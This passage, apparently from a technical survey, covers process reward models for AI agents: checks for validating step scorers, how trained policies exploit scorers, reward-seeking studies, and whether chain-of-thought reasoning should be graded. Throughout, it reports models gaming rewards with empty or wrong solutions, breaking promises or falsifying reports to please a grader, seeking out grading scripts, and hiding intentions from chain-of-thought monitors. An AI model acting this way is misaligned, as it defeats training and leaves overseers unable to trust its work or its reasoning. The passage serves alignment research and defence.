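Replay experiments work only if the restored state is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states five times each, and the copies of each state always agreed with one another. But in 9 of the 24 states, the copies behaved differently from the original run, and this rose to 20 of 24 when simulated tool failures were more frequent. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original.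 They would not have found the problem by comparing the copies only with each other or by comparing final results, which never changed.

### A validation procedure

A developer can combine these methods into five checks on a scorer before training a policy against it.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Blind double labeling | Whether the step criterion is clear enough for people to apply consistently | Whether the criterion is the right one |
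| Held-out environments | Whether the scorer works outside the tasks it learned from | Whether it will work in every other environment |
| Paired edits | Whether the score depends on the logic or on the wording | How often such errors occur in real attempts |
| Calibration | Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the step is good | Whether the scorer can tell good steps from bad |
| Correcting flagged steps | Whether the step affected this agent's result | Whether a harmless step was careless |

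In blind double labeling, two people should label the same steps without seeing each other's labels, any model's suggestions or the final result. The developer should report their agreement before any discussion, separately for each kind of step, because an overall figure can hide low agreement on one kind, such as the pure reasoning steps in Kim and colleagues' comparison. If language models supply the labels, the scorer under test should come from a different model family. Zhao and colleagues note that a model used for both is in effect grading its own output.

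Held-out environments should differ in their tools and rules as well as their questions. Qiu and colleagues used three scorers built for general reasoning to choose among attempts at data-analysis tasks. With 16 attempts per task, one of them raised success from 32.67% to 40.00%, but none beat a majority vote. A scorer's performance can also depend on which agent it judges. Oh and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter scorer on airline customer service, using 50 attempts by each of four agents. The probability that it scored a random success above a random failure was 0.71 for one agent but only 0.29 for another, meaning it usually gave higher scores to the second agent's failures.

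Even within one environment, all attempts at the same task should go into either the training data or the test data, not both. *ReCast* splits Who&When Pro this way. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of their trajectories and raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Their benchmark has five attempts at each task, so if the split was random, some of the gain could come from the judge having seen the same tasks in training.

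Paired edits change one thing at a time. For a wording pair, the developer might rewrite the March assumption as "After careful consideration, cancellations are negligible." The agent still hasn't counted anything, so the score should stay the same. For a logic pair, the developer leaves the sentence unchanged and adds an earlier query showing that only two of 40,000 orders were cancelled, so the score should rise. A scorer that doesn't use the history can't pass the logic pair, because the step is identical in both versions.

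*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made logic pairs for agents. Each case includes the history, the available tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Developers who write their own pairs should also test a simple rule that uses only length or position. Zhao and colleagues found a position shortcut in data on agents' permissions. The needed tool always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged every later tool got a perfect score without using any tool names.

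To check calibration, the developer sorts steps into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its share of good steps. With $n_b$ of the $n$ steps in group $b$, the usual summary is

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average score}_b - \text{share good}_b\big|$$

Suppose 100 steps score around 0.9 but only 70 are good, and another 100 score around 0.3 and 30 are good. The calibration error is 0.10, all of it from overconfidence in the first group. A scorer that gave every step 0.5, the overall share of good steps, would have a calibration error of zero but be useless, so the developer also needs to check whether good steps score higher than bad ones. Calibration matters most when the score is used as the reward, and the developer needs to recheck it as the policy changes. The labels must also match what the score means. If the scorer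 predicts the chance of success, the developer should compare its scores with the outcomes of continuations from each step, because an expert's label of +1 means only that the step was sound.

Finally, the developer should correct a sample of both flagged and approved steps and let the agent continue, with repeats of the original action as a control. Without approved steps in the sample, the test can't reveal errors the scorer missed. If correcting a flagged step makes no difference, the scorer may be wrong, the agent may have recovered anyway, or the failure may already have been unavoidable. In the March case, the developer could remove the monthly report and run both versions again to find out whether the assumption is dangerous without the report.

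## How trained agents exploit step scorers

A scorer can pass all five checks and still fail in training, because the checks use steps taken by existing agents. Training reinforces high-scoring steps, both the good ones and those the scorer overrates. As the overrated steps become more common, the policy's text also becomes less like the scorer's training data, so the scorer's errors are likely to grow.

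The following example, with invented figures, shows how this can happen with a scorer that is nearly always right. Suppose the March agent can do one of three things at step 3. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the original policy. Under the best policy, each action's probability is therefore its original probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

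| What the agent does at step 3 | Score | Before training | Strong pull ($\beta = 0.1$) | Weak pull ($\beta = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the cancelled orders | 0.80 | 60% | 93% | 3% |
| Assumes they don't matter | 0.20 | 39% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Assumes the same "after careful consideration" | 0.95 | 1% | 7% | 97% |
| Average score | | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The scorer badly misjudges about one in a hundred steps from the untrained agent. Training with a strong pull nearly eliminates the careless assumption, as the developer hoped, but with a weak pull the one overrated phrase comes to dominate the agent's steps. The average score rises in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which has happened.

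### Two scorers, two kinds of failure

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two open scorers for mathematics, using GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The scorer's output was the only reward, but the paper also tracked how many final answers were correct.

The first scorer, from Skywork, predicts the chance that a solution will succeed, and its prediction after the last step was the reward. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, which raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or roughly one of the contest's 30 problems.

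The second scorer, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

In a sense, the Qwen scorer made no mistake, since that sentence contains no error. It had also done well on some of the fixed examples. When Tiwari and colleagues planted unfounded assumptions in solutions, the score it gave fell by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for a larger Skywork scorer. The problem was its criterion, which covered correctness but not progress. A developer who tests a scorer on full solutions has little reason to notice this gap.

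Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 contest and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the policy had earned its higher reward through better reasoning, the reworded solutions should have kept it. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

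$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% remained after rewording, but it probably doesn't reflect sound mathematics either, because accuracy on the training problems was near zero. The comparison also lacks reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so it can't show how much rewording alone would lower a score.

Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork scorer's rating by only 0.02 on average. The two Skywork scorers may differ in their sensitivity to style. Another plausible explanation is that a random rewording of normal text seldom contains the phrases a scorer overrates most, while a policy trained on the score has thousands of attempts to find them.

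This experiment was close to a worst case. The policy was small, the problems were so hard that it could almost never earn reward by solving them, and no outcome reward penalized the empty sentence. Cheng and colleagues trained larger policies on easier problems and matched the accuracy of outcome training before their policy began to exploit the scorer.

### Over-optimization in an agent that could do the task

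Choudhury found the same divergence in the household game, where the agent was already succeeding most of the time. In one run with a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts, the success rate began to fall after 400 updates, from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising.

This scorer predicted success directly, so a vague criterion can't explain the decline. Choudhury says such hacking occurs when the policy moves too far from the attempts the scorer was trained on, or when the scorer had too few attempts to learn from. The decline was visible only because the game reports whether each task succeeded. Measuring success is hard at scale, and Choudhury says how to detect over-optimization reliably without doing so is an open question.

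### How the labels shape the hack

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two scorers built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same mathematics solutions. The supervised scorer learned from human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, while the unsupervised one learned without human labels or correct answers.

In place of labels, it used a language model's own token probabilities. The trainer writes a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a suspected error and a minus sign after the error, then checks how probable the model finds those signs. If $j$ is the position of the suspected first error, its score is

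$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. Suppose the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after three steps. An error at step 3 then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, compared with 0.22 for no error, 0.18 for an error at step 2 and 0.10 for one at step 1. The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and trains the scorer to pick positions that make the whole batch plausible.

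Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three policies against each scorer, using Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule. All three policies hacked the supervised scorer. A general seven-billion-parameter policy collapsed after about 30 updates and began returning blank lines or other very short replies, which still scored about 0.65. A mathematics policy of the same size collapsed within 50 updates, and a smaller one after several hundred.

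With the unsupervised scorer, both mathematics policies finished training with no sign of hacking. The general policy collapsed, but only after about 100 updates and in a different way. It wrote one correct opening step and then stopped. For example, when asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7| = 3$, it correctly split the equation into two cases but solved neither, and the scorer gave this reply 0.99.

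To separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third scorer with the ordinary supervised method on labels from the unsupervised scorer. With this scorer, the general policy stopped giving blank replies and instead packed its entire solution into one long step. The solution in the published example was correct. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels, though they tested the third scorer on only one policy model.

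| Scorer | Score used as the reward | What the policy ended up writing |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, predicts success | Last step | Elaborate wrong solutions |
| Qwen, looks for the first error | Lowest step | The same empty sentence every time |
| Supervised, with human labels | Roughly the lowest step | Blank or very short replies |
| Unsupervised | Roughly the lowest step | One correct opening step |
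| Supervised, with labels from the unsupervised scorer | Roughly the lowest step | A whole solution in one step |

The last four rows all involve the number of steps. Adding up positive scores rewards extra steps, while taking the lowest score rewards using fewer. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a low score to one sound step in twenty. A ten-step solution then has a 40% chance of getting at least one low score. Written as a single step, the same solution has a 5% chance. In mathematics, packing everything into one step does little harm to the answer, but it leaves the trainer without separate steps to score. An agent has less room to do this because it must wait for the environment's reply after each action, although it could still put many commands into one script.

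The unsupervised scorer averages only about 48 on ProcessBench, which tests how well scorers find the first error in a solution, and Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may lag behind the best supervised scorers there. Yet the smaller mathematics policy averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training with it, compared with 43.2% after training on correct answers. A scorer's accuracy on fixed examples therefore only weakly predicts how well it holds up in training.

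### Learning to side with the grader

Each of these policies exploited one scorer's weaknesses. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the current grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

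*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may hack its reward by skipping difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about how it will be graded. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. It is then hard to detect because it acts exactly like a model that follows its developers' intentions.

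Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The gap between the copies' behavior measures how far the model sides with the grader:

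$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader favors } f,\ \text{leadership opposes } f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{leadership favors } f)$$

Here $f$ is a behavior, and each rate is how often the copy with those beliefs shows it. The documents have to describe both parties. In early trials, they described only one party, and models assumed the others shared its preference, so a change in behavior didn't reveal whom the model was trying to satisfy.

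In the main honesty test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its coding task. The models were checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
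|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style across 14 evaluations. On average, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though unevenly, while its preferences between the other parties changed little.

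The method was checked on models whose tendencies were already known. An open model that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained to hack its rewards showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A second model with weaker hacking training changed much less.

Some checkpoints also looked for the grader directly, searching for it or opening it in up to a third of attempts on some of the tests. In one case, a model added irrelevant code to its answer because a grading script in its workspace checked for it. Developers who train agents with step scores should therefore keep the rubric and the scorer's code out of the environment, though a policy can still infer the scoring criteria from the rewards it receives.

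The study does not compare step rewards with outcome rewards, so it does not show whether scoring each step would make reward-seeking more or less likely. The trend may also be specific to certain models or kinds of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

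### Why reward-seeking might spread

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it produces behavior that training reinforces, and that how likely the pattern was to begin with also matters. Working out what the grader rewards may be rare at first, but it is useful almost everywhere.

Suppose a trainer runs 10,000 attempts. If all of them take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced as often as a general strategy such as reward-seeking. If the trainer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 100 chances, while the general strategy still gets 10,000. *Physics of RL* studies this idea in a toy mathematical model. Reward-seeking can still dominate after training when it starts out rarer than the local tricks, if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary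 between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues turn such arguments into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they tested on several models and training setups. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

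This prediction implies a trade-off for step scoring. Using many environments and scorers should reduce the reward a policy gains from exploiting any single scorer's weakness. But if the framework is right, the same variety increases the reward for learning to identify and satisfy whichever scorer the policy faces.

### Evidence for the remedies

Retraining the scorer has the best record so far. In Choudhury's experiments, success leveled off, then rose again after a new scorer learned from fresh attempts. Fresh attempts show the true results of the steps the policy has moved toward. In the example at the start of this section, they would show that "after careful consideration" usually leads to a wrong answer. A scorer that imitates human judgment needs new labels instead, which are expensive. Retraining may also fail against reward-seeking, because the policy could learn what the new scorer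 rewards without changing its underlying tendency.

The evidence for limiting how far the policy moves is weaker. Choudhury penalized distance from the previous round's policy, and Gadetsky and colleagues penalized distance from the starting model, but hacking occurred in both sets of experiments. Gadetsky and colleagues kept their penalty at the same low strength throughout, so their results don't show whether a stronger one would have helped. A stronger penalty would also hold back useful behavior that starts out rare. If the policy had counted the cancelled orders only 1% of the time at the start, the penalty that held back the overrated phrase would have held back the counting too.

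Several scorers used together can still miss over-optimization if the same steps exploit all of them. Choudhury trained several on different parts of the data to see whether they would reveal the over-optimization, but all their scores kept rising. Scorers that share a design and learn from the same agent's attempts are likely to share many weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining scorers with different weaknesses. Their own two would be natural candidates, because a scorer that predicts success should give little credit to an empty opening sentence, but they did not test the combination in training.

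Adding outcome rewards for only a few problems has had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues got their best accuracy by adding them for a tenth of the problems, but Gadetsky and colleagues found that the same proportion did not reliably delay hacking. The rewards seem to have helped the general policy, since two of three runs with the supervised scorer lasted long enough to save a checkpoint, whereas runs without outcome rewards collapsed too soon to evaluate. With the smaller mathematics policy, however, one run collapsed earlier with outcome rewards than without them.

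Checking only a tenth of attempts may be too little. If the policy could solve 70% of the checked problems and a correct answer earns 1, leaving replies blank loses only 0.07 per problem on average. Checking every attempt would raise that loss to 0.70. Blank replies earn more reward than real attempts whenever the scorer overrates them by more than the loss. Agrawal and colleagues' results also favor giving the outcome more control, since their policies did better when step scores applied only to groups in which every attempt had failed. Even checking every attempt won't discourage a hack that falsely passes the check, such as editing the monthly report.

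Early stopping can preserve much of the benefit of a flawed scorer. Choudhury's agent was 12 points better at its peak than after further training. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, the supervised scorer led the smaller mathematics policy to collapse, but its last checkpoints before the collapse averaged 45.8%, compared with 43.2% from training on correct answers. Developers have to save checkpoints often enough for this to work. Gadetsky and colleagues saved them every 50 updates, which was too late for policies that collapsed after 30.

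The developer also needs to know when to stop training. The most dependable signal is performance on a small set of tasks with known results that are never used in training. Without such tasks, the policy's output may give some warning. When Gadetsky and colleagues' policies collapsed, their replies suddenly became much shorter and their probabilities moved sharply away from the starting model's. But a check for short replies wouldn't catch a policy that learns to write elaborate wrong solutions.

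None of these signals would reveal a model that behaves well only because it believes the grader rewards good behavior. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Their method requires training two extra copies of a checkpoint for each pair of beliefs the developer wants to test.

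## Whether to reward a model's private reasoning

A developer who suspects that a model behaves well only to get high scores from its grader can look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts or answers. This text is useful evidence partly because training hasn't taught the model to make it look good, but a step reward based on the text could teach the model to do that.

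A step scorer can read three kinds of material.

| Material | Example from the March case | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and their effects | The query at step 4 and the figures it returned | The environment |
| Explanations | A note at step 6 that the average leaves out cancelled orders | The company |
| Private chain of thought | The assumption at step 3 | Nobody, though the developer may look |

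Scoring actions and explanations is fairly uncontroversial. Researchers disagree about scoring the chain of thought because developers also rely on it to notice misbehavior.

### Why developers want to leave it alone

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes training a model on coding tasks while a second model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating. The trained model often stated its plans openly in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The monitor was far more effective at detecting cheating when it had access to this reasoning as well as the model's actions. OpenAI expects this difference to grow, since nobody can realistically check 10,000 lines of expert code for a planted bug.

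OpenAI also found that penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning can lead it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. Light pressure produced more capable and better-aligned models in its experiments, but it still urges extreme caution because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions. If a company wants to show users reasoning that complies with its policies, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or clean up the text.

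OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) measured how well a monitor could predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it had relied on a hint. Across 24 environments, the monitor did substantially better in almost every setting when it read the model's reasoning than when it read only actions and outputs. Its predictions didn't get materially worse over two large reinforcement learning runs, and they improved in the early stages. Two runs are little evidence, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline at larger scales.

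### The case for scoring it

If nobody scores the reasoning, it can stay wrong even as the answers improve. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a four-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct final answers. On some problems, it made several failed attempts and then stated the correct answer without deriving it. When the model had to answer these problems without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems it had solved through other kinds of flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers.

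Training then used a scorer that applied a separate rubric to each problem. The main test counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME contest, the model solved 62.6% of the problems by this standard, compared with 26.7% after training on answers alone. Unexplained jumps to the answer fell by 71%. But for another 21.3% of the problems, the model still reached the correct answer only through unsound reasoning.

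Such flaws are common enough to affect training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzed 1,000 solutions from an eight-billion-parameter model. In the solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in those with incorrect answers, 49.9% were right. A reward based only on the answer would have reinforced those wrong steps and discouraged the right ones.

Training on answers can also make the reasoning worse. *GRACE* (2026) scored whether each step was supported by the text the model had been given. Training on answers improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered its average support score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a step reward improved both. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model's accuracy rose even when training rewarded only its reasoning, scored with rubrics the model itself had proposed.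 Training with random scores brought no improvement.

These experiments show that scoring reasoning can make it more accurate. They are weaker evidence about monitoring, because mathematics and reading questions give a model little reason to plan anything it would need to hide.

Supporters can also argue that rewarding sound steps is different from punishing admissions. A model can avoid a penalty for writing "I'll edit the report" by leaving the sentence out, but it can't earn a reward for a valid derivation without writing one. Whether this distinction holds depends on what the scorer checks. If it subtracts 0.4 for the March agent's statement that cancelled orders are too few to matter, and nothing for the query that follows, it is in effect punishing an admission, because an agent that silently makes the same assumption avoids the penalty. If it instead subtracts 0.4 for any query that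 includes orders of a kind the company didn't ask about, the agent can avoid the penalty only by fixing the query.

### Training reasoning to be more open

A reward can also favor reasoning that better helps a reader predict what the model will do. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) sample several attempts at the same task and test whether each output is more probable after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. In the March case, a plan to leave out cancelled orders would make the filtered query much more likely than "I'll compute the average" would, so the plan would receive a higher reward. Because the method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, the model has no particular monitor to evade during training. The method also limits how much training can change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to discourage private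 codes.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. One of these models cheated in 86.3% of its attempts at programming problems, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those. The method also helped with models that had not been impaired in this way. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the answer would be unsafe. Rewarding length alone worked much less well in both settings, so longer reasoning explains little of the gain.

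So optimizing the chain of thought doesn't always make it less revealing. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, and it is unclear whether the gains would persist under further training or deliberate evasion. Anwar and colleagues leave agents that work over many steps to future work, because sampling and scoring alternative continuations for them takes a lot of compute. Their reward also doesn't measure whether reasoning is sound, so the March agent could earn it by clearly stating its careless assumption and then acting on it.

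### The accidental cases of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed private reasoning to graders during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's case. Graders, which were language models whose scores fed into the reward, had access to the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

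In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that, because of an error, the code that computed rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, the code passed the reasoning to models that judged response quality. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that Mythos Preview became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

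Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. Redwood considers the repetition more worrying than the likely damage to current models, because future safety assessments will depend on developers training models the way they intended.

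Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain private reasoning, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is about 1%. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic test, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

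### What OpenAI's evidence could not detect

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably had little effect on how much its models' reasoning revealed. Its main reasons were that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores and that the models' results on its monitoring tests stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in those results, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

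Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models. A large, obvious effect would have shown up in these tests.

The monitoring tests might have missed a rare effect. In the reviewer's hypothetical example, the model mentions a troubling goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. That would be 15 trajectories in every million, though the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the tests would probably show no change. Its reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But the developer would have lost an early sign that something was wrong, and later models trained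 on this model's text might also learn not to mention such a goal. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed evidence of this kind.

A small effect on many trajectories would also be hard to rule out. Two graders that can't read the reasoning may disagree slightly because their instructions differ, so OpenAI's comparison could have missed a 1% effect from giving a grader access to the reasoning. Training runs are so large that even this could matter. If the full run covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, a 1% effect on 1.5% of them would be equivalent to grading the reasoning in 1.5 billion tokens.

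OpenAI also cited experiments in which deliberately grading a model's reasoning did not change several properties of that reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for the properties tested, but noted that a habit of occasionally mentioning a bad goal might change faster than the properties OpenAI measured. The review also relies on some statements by OpenAI staff that outsiders can't check. A reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good would find the case unconvincing.

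Other things may influence what models write more than accidents like these. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can also make reasoning less revealing. New models also learn from text written by older ones, including some that Anthropic had given incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but that the accidents aren't the main cause. Greenblatt suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and output, so training on one affects the other.

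### Whether the text reflects the computation

How useful this text is for monitoring and as a basis for rewards depends on how closely it is connected to what the model does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls this connection faithfulness and divides it into three requirements. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer or action.

- The reasoning is sufficient if it largely determines the answer, so that the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
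- It is complete if the prompt tells a reader almost nothing more about the answer once the reasoning is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer.

Suppose the company's request mentions that the manager expects an average of about $80, and the March agent picks a query that gives this figure. If the agent's reasoning discusses only order statuses, that reasoning is incomplete, even if it sounds sensible. To test whether the agent needed the reasoning to make its choice, someone has to alter the reasoning and replay the run.

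Real models often fall short of these requirements. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, based on tools that examine its internal activity. Anthropic claims only that a model is unlikely to be doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic that never appears in its text. In one of its tests, replacing Mythos Preview's mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance, which suggests the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

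Even when a step does affect the answer, its wording may not show it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps by running 50 continuations from each point in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have misread the setup, and later that it might have misplaced a point. The first remark had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Only 1.8% of one model's steps had a clear effect, and judges without special training were poor at finding them. Trained scorers did much better on solutions with wrong answers, but on correct solutions they achieved only 10% to 20% of the highest score that measurement noise allowed.

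This result is a problem for scorers meant to predict from the text how much a step contributed to success. It matters less for scorers that check whether a step is correct, because a correct step, like listing the tables in the March case, can leave the chance of success unchanged.

A scorer can also check whether the reasoning agrees with the facts and with the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues did this for a driving model in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026). If a fallen tree blocks the road, the model's description should mention the tree, its justification should follow from the description, and the planned path should carry out the decision. Rewarding this agreement raised the consistency of the reasoning by 4% and 18% over two other training methods, while driving performance stayed competitive. In artificially altered scenes, the model responded to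 rare changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose actions really follow from its reasoning would pass all these checks if the checks were perfect. But a model can also pass them by choosing the path some other way and writing a justification that fits. A reward on the text can therefore remove contradictions, but it can't show that the text produced the action. Such a reward is most likely to improve the action on hard tasks, where the model needs to write out intermediate steps. Monitoring would also suffer most on these tasks if the text became less candid.

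Jia, Benton and Easley keep the ordinary reward for the answer and give none for the reasoning text. They change the update so that training strengthens the route from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer more than the direct route from prompt to answer. In their experiments with misleading hints and flawed programming tests, the models became more open in their reasoning about the shortcuts they took.

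### Three options for a developer

Scoring only actions and their effects is the safest default for agents. It catches the faulty query at step 4 whether or not the agent wrote down the assumption behind it, and DM-PRM's results show that such scores can be very effective. Redwood's test, which changes the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes, can confirm that the scorer has no access to the reasoning.

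Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it will be candid, because flawed rewards for actions can also make it less useful to monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with output rewards that conflicted with the instructions, such as a reward for exceeding a word limit. The models learned to exploit these rewards, but their reasoning still mostly discussed the instructions, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the violations on average. When the training prompts included a description of what the reward seemed to favor, detection scores improved by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure.

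A developer can also score a separate explanation written for the user. This gives the agent a reason to report its work accurately, as long as the scorer checks the explanation against the log. In the March case, the developer could reward a note that the first total included cancelled orders and the agent had corrected it. The final message often needs this check because most Thinkingbox tasks don't examine it. But an explanation is a poor substitute for reading the reasoning. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their behavior, their answers helped a monitor less than the reasoning they wrote before answering.

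Scoring the reasoning for correctness alone makes the most sense when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof or a medical recommendation. The scorer should check claims against calculations and evidence, and shouldn't reward a reassuring tone or the absence of troubling thoughts. *FaithMed* scores each thought together with the search or answer that follows it, which makes it harder to earn reward through wording alone. The developer also has to balance this reward against the reward for answers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), simply adding a reward for faithful reasoning to a reward for correct answers left correctness almost unchanged during training.

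A developer who scores reasoning should keep a separate monitor that never influences the reward, and test it throughout training on tasks where a program can detect cheating. If the program finds as much cheating as before but the monitor flags less of it, the reasoning has become less informative, and the developer should stop rewarding it.
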